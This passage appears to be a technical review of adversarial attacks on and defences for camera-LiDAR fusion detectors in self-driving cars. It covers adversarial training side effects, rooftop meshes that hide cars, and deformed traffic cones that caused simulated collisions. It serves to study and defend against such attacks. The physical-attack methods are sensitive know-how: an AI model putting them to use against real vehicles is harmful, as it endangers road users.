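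Full-image training clearly improved robustness to weaker, transferred attacks. Wang and colleagues computed image changes on the camera-only detector and applied them to the early-fusion detector, as an attacker without access to the fusion detector's weights might do. They found no such benefit for LiDAR, where even white-box attacks had done little damage. Training on transferred image changes instead sharply reduced clean accuracy.

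### Weaker against attacks on the other sensor

Full-image training also made the fused detectors much more vulnerable to LiDAR attacks, both full and confined to cars. Wang and colleagues call such side effects "cross-channel externalities". Training on image changes inside cars' boxes did less harm, but the harm was still noticeable. LiDAR training usually weakened the detectors against image attacks too, but less severely. Only late fusion trained on LiDAR changes inside cars' boxes withstood image attacks as well as before.

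The linear model in Kim and Ghosh's appendix suggests how this can happen. If the model divides the shared weight equally between the two sensors, an attack on sensor 1 lowers the score by 2ε and an attack on sensor 2 lowers it by 2.73ε. Training only against attacks on sensor 1 moves all the shared weight to sensor 2. An attack on sensor 1 then lowers the score by only ε, but an attack on sensor 2 lowers it by 3.73ε.

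As this model predicts, adversarial training on one sensor made AVOD slightly more robust to attacks on that sensor and less robust to attacks on the other. But full-image training made early-fusion YOLOv4 less robust to attacks on either sensor. The model cannot produce this result, because its clean accuracy stays perfect however the shared weight is divided, whereas the real detector lost nearly half its clean score on Waymo. Adversarial training seems both to shift reliance between sensors and to cause general damage, in proportions that differ between detectors.

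AVOD was also more vulnerable through its LiDAR than through its camera. Wang and colleagues suggest the cause is its bird's-eye-view map, which preserves the shift of every point. The YOLOv4 versions use depth images, in which projection and interpolation smooth out some of this shift.

### Oversized boxes and the area under attack

After full-image training, the late-fusion detector drew a very large box around a car in an unattacked scene. Wang and colleagues call this "adversarial overfitting". They argue that an attacker who can change every pixel is unrealistically strong, and that training against one makes a detector too conservative. The box still contains the car but no longer shows where the car ends, so a vehicle relying on it might brake for a car in the next lane.

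They do not explain why the boxes should grow instead of shrinking or drifting. One possible reason is that a larger box can have a higher IoU when the object's position is uncertain. Suppose a car is 10 units wide, and the network cannot tell from the attacked features whether it is 2 units to the left or right of centre. A 10-unit box in the centre shares 8 units with the true box, and together they cover 12, so the IoU is 0.67. A 14-unit box covers both possible positions and has an IoU of 10/14, or 0.71. If the training loss rewards overlap, as many box losses do, the network should learn to draw the wider box.

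This tendency would also lower the clean score. A box that is 40% too wide and 40% too tall has an IoU of 0.51 with the true one, so under KITTI's 0.7 threshold for cars it counts as both a missed car and a false detection. Some of the lost mAP may therefore come from inaccurate boxes around cars that the detector still finds.

Adversarial overfitting has little in common with catastrophic overfitting, which is a sudden collapse in one-step training. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) distinguishes catastrophic overfitting from robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack declines gradually as training continues. In the detectors of Wang and colleagues, adversarial overfitting appears on clean images, and they attribute it to the choice of training attack.

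Restricting that attack to cars during training reduced the problem. Detectors trained on changes inside cars' bounding boxes withstood full-image attacks nearly as well as detectors trained on full-image attacks, and withstood attacks inside the boxes much better. With attacks on both sensors, cars-only training almost always did better even when the test attack covered the entire input, which Wang and colleagues call very surprising.

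YOLOv4 receives images of 640 by 640 pixels, or about 1.2 million colour values, and a car that fills 100 by 60 pixels accounts for 18,000 of them. If each value can push the detector's score equally far, as in the linear example used earlier for noise and attacks, an attack on the full image is almost 70 times as strong as one confined to the car, with the same limit per pixel. Real networks depend more on pixels near the object, so the true factor is surely smaller. Still, full-image training may present the network with examples that no setting of its weights could handle, and trying to fit them could ruin what it had learned about ordinary scenes.

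Another possible reason is that the network learned to use the outline of the altered region as a clue. The training program uses the correct boxes from the dataset to confine the changes to cars, so the altered region has exactly the outline that the detector is supposed to predict. The same clue would be present in test attacks of the same kind, but not in an attack with a sticker on a car door. Wang and colleagues could have tested for this by shifting or enlarging the altered region, but they did not.

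### Training on both sensors at once

Kim and Ghosh concluded from their linear analysis that adversarial training on all sensors together should also protect against single-source attacks. Wang and colleagues tested this by altering the image and the point cloud of each training example at the same time. This made early fusion more robust than the original detector to both full-image and full-LiDAR attacks, though they did not consider the improvement striking. Late fusion remained worse than the original under image attacks. All the jointly trained detectors were also less robust than the original to LiDAR attacks inside cars' bounding boxes.

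AVOD benefited more from joint training. It was about as robust to LiDAR attacks as after LiDAR training alone, and far more robust to image attacks. Joint training therefore avoided most of the side effect that training on one sensor had on the other.

The paper does not explain why the gains were so small, but the reason may be that the training attacks altered both sensors at once. Such training can teach the network to extract features that are harder to disturb, but not to rely on the LiDAR when only the camera is wrong. The linear example also showed that a joint attack does not favour a balanced division of the shared weight.

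Training might work better if it alternated attacks between the sensors, or used whichever single-sensor attack did more damage, as MaxSSN does with noise. Yang, Lin and colleagues trained the odd-one-out network on separate attacks against each input, with good results, but they kept the feature extractors frozen. Wang and colleagues only compared attacking one fixed sensor with attacking both at once.

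### How much weight these results can bear

The test sets were small, with 202 frames from Waymo and 118 from KITTI. The scores are averages over cars, pedestrians and cyclists, and cyclists are rare in most driving data, so a third of the score can depend on a handful of boxes. The paper gives no error margins for clean mAP. The drop from 0.361 to 0.200 is too large to be sampling error, but the 0.011 difference between early and late fusion could easily be due to chance.

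The original detectors were not strong either, having been trained from scratch on a tenth of the data. They were trained for 300 epochs and the adversarial versions for 25. It is unclear from the paper whether those 25 epochs continued from the finished detector or started again from random weights. If they started again, the shorter training could account for some of the lost accuracy. Wang and colleagues tried a much longer schedule and found no gain in robustness, but they don't report its effect on clean accuracy.

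An adversarially pretrained backbone might also change the outcome. Such backbones greatly helped the camera-only detectors of Li, Chen and Hu, but nobody in the work discussed here has tried one in a fused detector.

It is also uncertain how closely the attacks resemble physical ones. A change of 2 units per pixel is too faint to print on a car and photograph reliably, whereas a real patch can use any colours but covers a much smaller area. No laser or object moves each LiDAR point independently by up to 0.3 metres while leaving the rest of the scene unchanged. Confining the changes to cars makes only their location more realistic. Training on rendered objects comes closer to what a physical attacker can do.

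All the attacks also targeted the position and size of bounding boxes. The trained detectors might have ranked differently under an attack on the detector's confidence, such as the one Park and colleagues used to hide cars.

### Newer training methods

Recent work on fused detectors has used adversarial perturbations mainly to improve ordinary accuracy. Shihao Li, Jingsong Li and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting 3D Object Detection with Adversarial Adaptive Data Augmentation Strategy*, added them to the camera branch of BEVFusion. For each training image, their method takes these steps:

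1. Extract the image's features and turn them into probabilities.
2. Add a small random perturbation to the image, extract the features again, and measure how far the two sets of probabilities differ.
3. Use the gradient of that difference to find the direction in which the features change fastest.
4. Add a perturbation in that direction to the original image, and add the resulting difference in features to the detector's training loss.

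The method computes the perturbation without using the correct boxes. It penalises any change in the image features, whether or not the change would cause a detection error, and it does not alter the point cloud. The detector still learns its boxes from the image branch's ordinary task loss, and the perturbation adds a penalty to that loss.

On nuScenes-mini, a ten-scene sample of nuScenes, clean mAP rose from 48.1 to 49.6, and each epoch took 22% longer. On KITTI, a different fused detector improved from 64.1 to 64.9. Replacing the adversarial perturbation with Gaussian noise gave 49.0 on nuScenes-mini, so the adversarial direction accounts for 0.6 points of the gain. The gain also depends on the size of the random perturbation in step 2. Of eight sizes, the best gave 49.6 and the worst gave 48.1, the same as no perturbation. Shihao Li and colleagues chose the size using the same validation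 data as in the final comparison.

They describe their detector as more robust, but they did not test it against any attack. In their comparison, training with ten-step PGD perturbations reached an even higher clean mAP of 50.2 but took about twice as long. This seems to contradict the losses that Wang and colleagues found. The sizes of the perturbations and of the dataset may explain the difference, since mild changes to the images can act as additional training data when there are only ten scenes to learn from. The higher clean mAP does not show that such a detector would withstand an attacker who optimised against it.

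Curriculum-guided training, also from 2025, deals with attacks more directly but only on LiDAR. The detector, a version of the widely used PointPillars, first learns from clean scenes ordered from easy to hard, then from point clouds with adversarial perturbations whose size adjusts during training. This should avoid overwhelming the network early on, as may have happened in the full-image training of Wang and colleagues. However, both the training and the tests used one-step gradient perturbations, so good scores could reflect either robustness or catastrophic overfitting. The method also has no camera input, so side effects on a second sensor can't be checked.

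Work from 2026 has concentrated on making one-step training more reliable. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) still describes fast training as susceptible to the collapse. *SORA* groups the existing remedies by strategy, including more randomness in the perturbations, penalties on abnormal training examples, and step sizes that adapt to each image. The penalty in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* applies to examples whose loss falls when it should rise, and adds almost no computation to training. These remedies address the collapse under multi-step attacks on a single input. They could reduce the computation needed to repeat the experiments by Wang and colleagues and make the results easier to trust, but they include nothing that would stop a fused detector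 from shifting its reliance to the sensor that was not attacked in training.

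## Adversarial training on simulated objects

Simulated physical attacks provide more realistic training examples than the pixel and point changes that Wang and colleagues used. The attacker can choose only the shape and colours of a virtual object, and each change to the image comes with a matching change to the point cloud.

### A strange load on the roof

Tu, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection*, began with detectors that use only LiDAR. They put a simulated object on a car's roof and tried to make the detector miss the car underneath. Other traffic seldom blocks the roof from view, and real cars carry furniture and canoes there.

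The object is a mesh, a closed surface made of triangles. It starts as a sphere with 162 corner points, or vertices, and the attack moves them within limits of 0.7 metres from the centre horizontally and 0.5 metres vertically. For each vehicle, the program fits a car model to the LiDAR points to find the roof. It then traces the LiDAR's beams and adds a point wherever one hits the mesh. The attack looks for the shape that minimises

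$$\sum_{b} -\mathrm{IoU}(b, b^*)\,\log\big(1-\mathrm{score}(b)\big)$$

Here $b^*$ is the car's true box, and the sum covers all predicted boxes that overlap it and have a score above 0.1. A box with an IoU of 0.8 and a score of 0.9 contributes 1.84, and lowering its score to 0.2 reduces its contribution to 0.18. A single mesh has to work on every car in the training data, so an attacker could use it without knowing the scene in advance.

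The main target was PIXOR, a detector that divides space into blocks and records only whether each block contains a point. Gradients can't pass through that step, so Tu, Ren and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which keeps 16 candidate meshes, combines the better ones and adds random changes. The finished mesh hid 77.3% of the KITTI cars that PIXOR had detected.

They then compared two defences. The first places a random shape on a randomly chosen vehicle in every training scene. The second, adversarial training, alternates one update of the mesh with one update of the detector and restarts from a new random mesh every 30 steps. The table gives attack success rates as percentages. For the couch, canoe and bike, the attack started from a model of the ordinary object and could move each vertex by at most 3 centimetres.

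| Training | Free shape | Couch | Canoe | Bike | Clean AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.3 | 68.6 | 59.5 | 32.4 | 74.37 |
| Random objects | 14.4 | 12.4 | 19.6 | 14.0 | 74.92 |
| Adversarial training | 10.8 | 5.6 | 18.7 | 11.4 | 73.97 |

Tu, Ren and colleagues attacked the defended detectors adaptively, optimising a new mesh against each one. Their genetic algorithm worked about as well as a gradient attack on an undefended variant of PIXOR that passes gradients. A gradient attack might still find shapes that the genetic algorithm misses once the detector is harder to fool.

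Training on random objects achieved most of the improvement without lowering clean AP. This is surprising because training on random distortions made almost no difference against the camera attacks of Park and colleagues. One reason is that the detector had seen hardly any loaded roofs in training. An ordinary couch hid 23.3% of cars before the attack moved any vertices. The attacker also has far fewer numbers to choose, since 162 vertices have only 486 coordinates. The factor of $\sqrt{d}$ that separates chosen changes from random ones is therefore about 22, compared with 735 for a small colour image. This rough comparison suggests why random examples cover the attacker's options much better here.

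### One object in two sensors

Tu, Li and colleagues extended the attack to MMF, a detector that fuses camera and LiDAR features in a bird's-eye view. The mesh now also has a texture, with a 5 by 5 grid of colours on each of its 320 triangles. That adds 24,000 colour values to the 486 coordinates. To insert the object into a scene, the program takes four steps:

1. Find the car's roof and place the mesh at its centre.
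2. Trace the LiDAR's beams. Where a beam hits both the mesh and something in the original scene, keep the nearer point.
3. Draw the mesh into the image from the camera's position, with light from one direction to imitate the sun.
4. Estimate the distance of every pixel in the original image and remove any part of the mesh that a nearer surface would hide.

Gradients can flow back from the detector's output through the rendering to the shape and colours. The attack minimises the earlier loss for hiding the car, plus a term that rewards confident boxes where no object exists and a term that keeps the surface smooth.

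Tu, Li and colleagues tested the attack on KITTI and on XENITH, their own dataset of 77,818 vehicles recorded in North American cities. They count a car as missed if the detector found it before the attack but afterwards reports no box that overlaps it with an IoU above 0.7. The false-object rate is the share of attacks that produce at least one new box away from any real object. An attack succeeds overall if it causes a missed car or a false object. The table gives the rates on XENITH in per cent.

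| Detector and object | Missed cars | False objects | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiDAR only, optimised shape | 23.80 | 10.70 | 32.60 |
| Fusion, random object | 5.06 | 4.15 | 9.17 |
| Fusion, optimised through LiDAR | 9.52 | 6.21 | 15.33 |
| Fusion, optimised through image | 42.81 | 10.78 | 49.59 |
| Fusion, optimised through both | 43.15 | 11.77 | 49.76 |

All of these attacks are joint, since the object always appears in both sensors' data. "Optimised through image" means that the object was designed using only gradients from the image branch. Such an object had almost the full effect, while one designed using only gradients from the LiDAR branch had little more effect than a random object.

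Adding the camera therefore protected the detector from objects designed to fool its LiDAR but exposed it to objects designed to fool its camera. On XENITH the second effect was larger, and the overall attack success rate rose from 32.60% against the LiDAR-only detector to 49.76% against the fusion detector. On KITTI the two effects nearly cancelled out, with rates of 33.23% against the LiDAR-only detector and 34.68% against the fusion detector.

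The size of the effect also depends on how many LiDAR points the fusion step uses. For each square of the bird's-eye-view map, MMF finds the nearest LiDAR points and adds the image features at their corresponding pixels to the square's LiDAR features. The main experiments used one point per square. When Tu, Li and colleagues retrained the detector with three, five and seven points, the attack's overall success rate was 37.36%, 41.54% and 62.05%, with no clear trend. Clean AP stayed between 84.4 and 84.8. Detectors that are nearly equally accurate on clean data can thus differ in vulnerability by about 25 percentage points, which matters when judging a defence that also involves retraining.

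### Free adversarial training

Inserting and optimising such an object takes much more computation than changing pixels. Standard adversarial training was impractical because it would have to optimise a strong object from scratch before every update of the detector. Tu, Li and colleagues therefore borrowed from a faster method that Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, had designed for image classifiers.

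Training with a seven-step PGD attack takes about eight times the computation of ordinary training, because each attack step needs its own pass through the network to compute gradients. Free adversarial training computes the gradients for the weights and the input in the same pass, with almost no extra computation, and updates the weights and the perturbation together. One step makes only a weak attack, so the method trains on each batch several times in a row, and the perturbation grows stronger with each repeat. It divides the number of epochs by the number of repeats to keep the total number of passes unchanged.

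On CIFAR-10, a classifier trained this way with eight repeats was 46.8% accurate under a 20-step PGD attack, compared with 45.8% for one trained with seven-step PGD. Training took 785 minutes instead of 5,418. Clean accuracy was 86.0%, against 87.3% for PGD training and 95.0% for ordinary training. The method is still in use, for example in *Defense That Attacks* (2025).

The perturbation for each new batch starts from the one for the previous batch, even though the images are different. *SORA* relates this to universal perturbations, which fool a network on many images. Reuse suits the rooftop object even better, since the same object goes on every car and an improvement found on one batch usually helps on the next.

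Tu, Li and colleagues kept one object throughout training and updated it five times for every update of the detector. Their method differs from the original "free" adversarial training because most passes update only the object, not the detector as well. It reduces computation by reusing the same object instead of optimising a new one each time. The detector changes slowly, so a few updates may be enough to keep the object effective against it.

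Because the detector trains only on successive versions of a single object, it might learn to recognise that object rather than to cope with strange roof loads in general. The earlier LiDAR-only training reduced this risk by starting from a new mesh every 30 steps.

### Feature denoising

Because the image branch was the weak point, Tu, Li and colleagues also changed the network's design by adding feature denoising. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018) had noticed, in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, that a small change to an image's pixels grows as it passes through a classifier's layers. By the middle of the network, it causes strong activations in irrelevant parts of the image.

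Their remedy is a block that replaces the feature at each position $i$ with a weighted mean of the features at all positions $j$:

$$y_i = \frac{1}{\mathcal{C}(x)}\sum_{j} f(x_i, x_j)\, x_j$$

The function $f$ gives more weight to positions with similar features, and $\mathcal{C}$ scales the result. Suppose a feature has the value 0.2 across a stretch of road, and an attack raises it to 1.0 at one position. If the mean gives equal weight to that position and three similar ones nearby, the result is 0.4. Averaging also blurs real detail, so the block passes the result through a 1×1 convolution and adds it to the original features. The network learns how strongly to apply the correction.

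The blocks are meant to be used with adversarial training. On ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, they raised an adversarially trained classifier's accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack from 52.5% to 55.7%. With ordinary training, they made no clear difference to clean accuracy. Tu, Li and colleagues placed them throughout MMF's image network.

### Results on XENITH

The table gives attack success rates in per cent. The simplest defence, JPEG compression, removes fine detail from each image before detection, because an attack might depend on that detail.

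| Defence | Missed cars | False objects | Overall | Clean AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.15 | 11.77 | 49.76 | 84.64 |
| JPEG compression | 43.19 | 9.45 | 49.60 | 84.52 |
| Adversarial training | 7.83 | 8.29 | 14.97 | 84.16 |
| Adversarial training and denoising | 3.57 | 7.53 | 10.82 | 83.97 |

JPEG compression did not change how often the detector missed cars. Tu, Li and colleagues suggest that the object has to work from many distances and angles, so its texture cannot depend on the fine detail that compression removes.

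Adversarial training lowered the overall attack success rate by 35 points and clean AP by half a point. The 35-point drop is larger than the spread between undefended detectors with different fusion settings, so ordinary variation between training runs is unlikely to explain it. Denoising lowered the success rate by a further 4 points, but this effect is less certain because the paper reports only one result per defence. With both defences, the detector missed 3.57% of cars, fewer than the 5.06% that the undefended detector missed with a random object present.

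These figures would be more convincing if we knew that Tu, Li and colleagues had optimised a new object against each defended detector. They say they did so in the LiDAR-only work, but in the fusion paper they describe updating the object during training without explaining how they obtained the one used for testing. If they reused the object designed for the undefended detector, they tested a transferred attack, and an adaptive attack would probably succeed more often.

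Judging by the LiDAR-only experiments, retraining alone would not have stopped a reused object from working. Tu, Ren and colleagues trained PIXOR twice from different random starting weights, and a mesh made for one copy still hid 53.9% or 73.5% of cars from the other, depending on the direction. So the fall to about 15% reflects something the detector learned about the attack. But objects transferred between KITTI and XENITH, which had different cameras and somewhat different versions of MMF, succeeded only 17% to 18% of the time. A reused object's success rate could therefore fall to about 15% even if the detector had little resistance to a new one. The best reason for optimism is the LiDAR-only result, where success fell from 77.3% to 10.8% even with a new mesh.

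### How a roof object creates a car far away

Adversarial training and denoising reduced missed cars by more than 90%, but reduced false objects by only about a third, from 11.77% to 7.53%. Tu, Li and colleagues attribute the difference to how MMF matches pixels with LiDAR points. Some false cars appeared far from the simulated object, along the same line of sight from the camera.

Suppose the object is on a car 15 metres away, with a wall 60 metres away behind it. Take a camera in which one pixel covers a thousandth of the distance, or 1.5 centimetres at 15 metres, and ignore the gap between camera and LiDAR. A false car can then arise as follows:

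1. A LiDAR beam passes 5 centimetres to the side of the object and hits the wall. The LiDAR correctly records a point at 60 metres.
2. To find image features for that point, the detector projects it into the image, where it lands about 3 pixels from the object's edge.
3. The detector reads the image features at that position. Each feature depends on a whole patch of surrounding pixels, so the object's texture affects it even though the pixel itself shows the wall.
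4. On the bird's-eye-view map, the squares closest to the wall point receive those features. LiDAR points are sparse at this distance, so one point may supply several squares.
5. The fusion layer adds the image features to the squares' LiDAR features. If the texture has made them strong enough, they dominate the sum, and the detector reports a car at the wall.

Timing errors can cause the same mismatch. A camera records its image in an instant, while a spinning LiDAR collects points over a full rotation. A vehicle travelling at 15 metres per second moves 0.75 metres in a twentieth of a second. For a point 60 metres ahead and 20 metres to the side, this movement shifts the correct image position by about 4 pixels, enough to place a distant point on the object's outline or inside it.

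Adversarial training can make the object's features less like a car's, but it does not change where the fusion layer sends them. The detector could also learn to give less weight to strong image features at long range. It would then miss real distant cars, for which there are few LiDAR points and the camera matters most. Tu, Li and colleagues conclude that the fusion layer needs to account for geometry, context and when each point was measured, but they did not build such a layer. It could, for instance, ignore image features close to the edge of a much nearer object, although it would then lose information about real cars that are partly hidden.

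It is unclear how much of the remaining false-object rate comes from these mismatches, because the evidence consists of example scenes and maps of the image features, without a count of how many false cars were distant. The LiDAR-only detector also produced false objects, in 10.70% of attacks, although it has no image features to misplace. The undefended detectors with five and seven LiDAR points per square had false-object rates of 7.13% and 7.55%, about the same as the defended detector. Adversarial training may therefore have reduced false objects even less than the fall from 11.77% suggests.

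An attacker interested mainly in false objects could probably also exceed these rates. The main experiments emphasised hiding cars, because Tu, Li and colleagues considered missed cars more dangerous. When they gave the false-object term ten times the weight, the attack on the undefended detector produced more false cars but lost most of its success at hiding real ones. They don't report repeating this test on the defended detectors.

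### Why the cost was so much lower than with pixel attacks

Full-image adversarial training reduced the clean score of Wang and colleagues' early-fusion detector on Waymo by nearly half and often made the detector easier to attack. Training on rooftop objects lowered AP by less than a point and prevented most of the missed cars. The scores measure different tasks, but the contrast is too large for the difference in tasks to be the main reason.

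A small dataset and simple one-step attacks may have worsened Wang and colleagues' results, but they can't explain the whole difference. Xie and colleagues used 1.28 million images and 30-step attacks, and adversarial training still lowered their classifier's clean accuracy from 78.9% to 62.3%. By contrast, the LiDAR-only training on rooftop objects used 6,864 vehicles from KITTI and lowered AP by just 0.4 points. The type of attack seems to matter more than the amount of data.

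A pixel attack can alter the whole image and use a new pattern for every scene. The rooftop attack can vary only about 24,500 numbers, must use the same values for every car, and leaves most of the scene unchanged. The car's doors, wheels and windows remain visible to both sensors, so the detector still has evidence of the car and mainly has to learn not to disregard it because of a strange object on the roof. Wang and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since clean accuracy fell less when they confined the pixel changes to cars.

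The object also appears in both sensors' data during training, so neither sensor is completely safe for the detector to rely on. This might limit the side effects that Wang and colleagues saw on the sensor left out of training. But the attack works mostly through the image, so the detector could still have learned to rely on LiDAR. Tu, Li and colleagues do not report the defended detector's results separately for objects designed through each branch, or test it against attacks on LiDAR alone.

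This defence is less demanding but also narrower. Tu, Li and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial training is specific to one kind of attack and may not work against others. They tested the defended detectors only with a mesh on a car's roof, only on XENITH, and only in simulation. Their renderer leaves out shadows, reflections and transparent materials, whereas Cao and colleagues 3D-printed their object and recorded it with real sensors.

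Adversarial training can give limited protection even against a different roof load. In the LiDAR-only experiments, the canoe still hid 18.7% of cars after adversarial training, compared with 5.6% for the couch. The canoe was 3.5 metres long, while the mesh that the attack could shape freely was at most 1.4 metres across. Training with random objects left the canoe's success rate at almost the same level, 19.6%, and most of those objects were probably also much shorter than a canoe.

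## Objects that deceive both sensors at once

A camera and a LiDAR measure different things, but the readings of both depend on the shape of the object in front of them. A dent in a traffic cone changes how light falls on the surface and where the laser pulses land, which alters both the camera's pixels and the LiDAR's point cloud. One object can therefore corrupt the data of both sensors, and the two alterations match in place and time because they have the same cause.

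Cao and colleagues chose to attack the camera and LiDAR together through an object's shape. A sticker works mainly on the camera, and when they wrote, nobody had shown that a laser fired at a LiDAR could also fool a camera-based detector. An attacker could combine a sticker with a laser but would have to synchronise them, whereas a misshapen object only has to stand on the road.

### A shift that both sensors share

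In the linear model of Kim and Ghosh, the weight $\beta_3$ of the shared information $z_3$ is the sum of $g_1$ and $g_2$, one for each sensor's copy. They do not analyse an object that alters both copies, but the result takes one line. If the object shifts each copy by the same amount $e$, the error is

$$g_1^T(z_3+e)+g_2^T(z_3+e)-\beta_3^Tz_3=(g_1+g_2)^Te=\beta_3^Te$$

The error does not depend on how the model divides the weight between the two sensors. With $\beta_3 = 2$ and $e = 0.5$, the error is 1 whether the model takes the shared information from one sensor, from both equally, or in the proportions that minimise the MaxSSN loss. The division does matter when the noise in each sensor is independent, because such noise partly cancels when the weight is divided evenly.

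A real object will seldom shift both copies by exactly the same amount. Suppose the shifts are $e+d$ and $e-d$. The error is then

$$\beta_3^Te+(g_1-g_2)^Td$$

An even division removes the second term, which comes from disagreement between the sensors, but leaves the first. Rebalancing can therefore help only to the extent that the sensors disagree. An odd-one-out fusion layer has the same limit, since it needs at least one input that contradicts the altered ones.

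The remaining option is to reduce $e$ itself. The feature extractors would have to produce nearly the same features for a deformed cone as for an ordinary one, and the obvious way to train them to do this is adversarial training on such objects.

### A traffic cone that neither detector finds

MSF-ADV, an attack by Cao and colleagues, is designed to make a car fail to detect an obstacle in its lane and drive into it. It assumes a white-box attacker, who might have reverse-engineered a purchased car or might target open-source software. The attacker can also record images and point clouds on the chosen road in advance.

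The program starts from a virtual model of an ordinary object and moves its vertices by at most 2 centimetres along each axis, without changing its colour. It renders the result into recorded camera and LiDAR data, runs both detectors, and uses gradients to lower their confidence. It repeats this for many positions and angles so that the shape keeps deceiving them as the car approaches. Sorting LiDAR points into cells blocks gradients, so the program replaces that step with a smooth approximation during the search. A genetic algorithm, which uses no gradients, succeeded in only 9% of scenes, even with twice as many trial shapes.

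They tested the detectors from Baidu Apollo and Autoware, which both use rule-based fusion. Two LiDAR detectors from different versions of Apollo and two camera detectors gave four pairs. An attack counted as successful only if both detectors in a pair missed the object, in which case no rule for combining their boxes could recover it. The criterion is strict, because a fusion rule might also discard an object that one detector had found.

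The objects were a traffic cone one metre high, a bench and a toy car large enough for a child to sit in. For each object, Cao and colleagues selected 100 KITTI scenes in which the detectors always found the ordinary version. They placed the altered version 7 metres ahead, roughly the braking distance at 25 miles per hour. The detectors missed the cone and the bench in every scene, and the toy car in 91% to 97% of scenes, depending on the pair of detectors.

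Random dents of a similar average size hid the cone in only 8% of scenes, so the detectors did not simply fail on damaged cones. The optimised shape still succeeded in 93% of scenes when the limit on changes was lowered to 1 centimetre, and in 76% at half a centimetre. At distances between 5 and 35 metres, the average success rate stayed above 95%.

The attacker may not need the exact detectors the car uses. Toy cars designed against one pair of detectors succeeded against the other pairs about 75% of the time on average. But two pairs can share a camera or LiDAR detector, so this is an easier test than attacking an unrelated system.

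In a survey of 105 drivers who were shown rendered images, about 60% accepted the adversarial cone as a valid traffic cone, about the same share as for the ordinary cone. The low acceptance of the ordinary cone suggests that the rendering itself looked odd to many drivers.

### Printed objects and simulated crashes

All those success rates come from simulated physical attacks. Cao and colleagues also printed objects and recorded them with real sensors, but no test combined a full-size object, both sensors and a moving car.

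| Test | What was real | Result with the altered object | Result with the ordinary object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube, 75 cm wide, on a road | Object, car and LiDAR | Missed in 107 of 108 LiDAR frames | Detected in 84 of 99 frames |
| Cone at 1:6.67 scale, newer LiDAR detector | Small object, camera and LiDAR | Missed by both sensors at 18 of 20 positions | Detected at 19 of 20 positions |
| Same cone, older LiDAR detector | Small object, camera and LiDAR | Missed by both sensors at 17 of 20 positions | Detected at 16 of 20 positions |
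| Apollo in a driving simulator | Apollo's software | Collision in 100 of 100 runs | No collision in 100 runs |

The road test shows that a printed shape that evades detection in simulation can also do so with a real LiDAR. However, the test used only one cube, an older Apollo detector and no camera. Successive frames of a recording are also similar, so the 107 misses are weaker evidence than misses in 107 separate trials would be.

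Cao and colleagues used the miniature because they had lost access to the car. They put the small cone on a printed road in the laboratory, recorded it with a phone camera and a 16-beam LiDAR, and scaled the points up to full size. They tested it in the area where the detectors found the ordinary cone most reliably, which corresponds to 3 to 3.5 metres ahead of a real car. The cone was designed for the newer LiDAR detector, so the third row shows a transferred attack. With 20 positions, a measured success rate of 90% is compatible with a true rate of about 70% to 99%.

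In the simulator, Apollo drove at 30 kilometres per hour along a single lane. Both detectors missed the altered cone in every frame, so the car never braked. Unlike a detection score, this test covers the planning and control software, but it again used rendered sensor data.

None of these tests included a trained fusion layer. Cao and colleagues argue that their method also applies to one, but leave testing this to future work. The closest evidence comes from Tu, Li and colleagues, whose roof-mounted object made a trained fusion detector miss a car or detect a false object in about half of the attacks. The two results are hard to compare because the cone is itself the object to detect, while the roof-mounted object leaves most of the car unchanged.

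### Smoothing, retraining and adversarial training

Cao and colleagues first tried four ways of processing the sensor data before detection, without retraining any network:

- Bit-depth reduction rounds the values in the image and the point cloud to fewer levels.
- Median smoothing replaces each pixel or LiDAR point with the median of its surroundings.
- JPEG compression, which Tu, Li and colleagues also tried, applies only to the image.
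- An autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce ordinary images from a compressed version, reconstructs the image.

Each of the four methods has an adjustable strength. At first, stronger processing sometimes disrupted the attack, but beyond some point it degraded the data so much that the detectors missed even the ordinary cone, and the attack success rate rose again. Median smoothing worked best, lowering the success rate to 66% without affecting detection of the ordinary cone. The true protection is probably smaller, because the attacker did not adapt to the processing, and Cao and colleagues note that adaptive attacks have defeated all four methods before.

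They then retrained a detector in two ways. Apollo's training data are not public, so they could retrain only YOLOv3, the camera detector from Autoware, and left the LiDAR detector unprotected. The object was the bench, and to label the training data, they rendered an ordinary bench at the same position and used the boxes the detector drew around it.

The simpler method, data augmentation, added images of altered benches to the training data and lowered the attack success rate to 69%. The second method, adversarial training, was adapted from Zhang and Wang. Each training update used a randomly deformed bench, with two PGD steps to strengthen the attack. After more than 900 epochs, the attack still succeeded 95% of the time. Detectors retrained with either method found the ordinary bench in every scene.

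| Defence | Object | Part protected | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median smoothing | Cone | Camera and LiDAR | 66% |
| Training on altered objects | Bench | Camera | 69% |
| Two-step adversarial training | Bench | Camera | 95% |

Protecting the camera alone could in principle be enough, since the attack fails whenever either detector finds the object. But these success rates do not show what would happen if both detectors were given the same training. It is also unclear whether Cao and colleagues optimised new benches against the retrained detectors. If they reused the old benches, the rates of 69% and 95% are lower than an adaptive attacker could expect.

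### Two steps against a thousand

Cao and colleagues suspect that the 95% result arose because the objects used in training were too easy. Most of the evidence supports this over the alternative, that adversarial training does not work against deformed objects. Too little training does not explain the result, because the detector had stopped improving after about 83 epochs.

The full attack tries about 1,000 shapes per scene, while the training attack stopped after two steps and then discarded its object. Random dents hid the cone from Apollo's detectors in only 8% of scenes. If YOLOv3 detects randomly shaped benches about as reliably, and two steps change them little, then it could already find most of the training objects, and training on them would barely help it detect the shapes it misses.

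Training on roof-mounted objects was more successful, which suggests that keeping the object for longer helped. Tu, Ren and colleagues kept each mesh for 30 steps, and Tu, Li and colleagues kept one object throughout. Their objects could therefore improve over many updates, whereas Cao and colleagues discarded their benches too soon for that.

One-step adversarial training can work against pixel changes because a single large step can take nearly every pixel to the edge of its allowed range. An object's shape affects the data less directly. Moving one vertex changes both the shading and where beams land, and some changes have no effect because the surface faces away from the sensor. A short search may therefore come much closer to the strongest pixel attack than to the strongest deformation.

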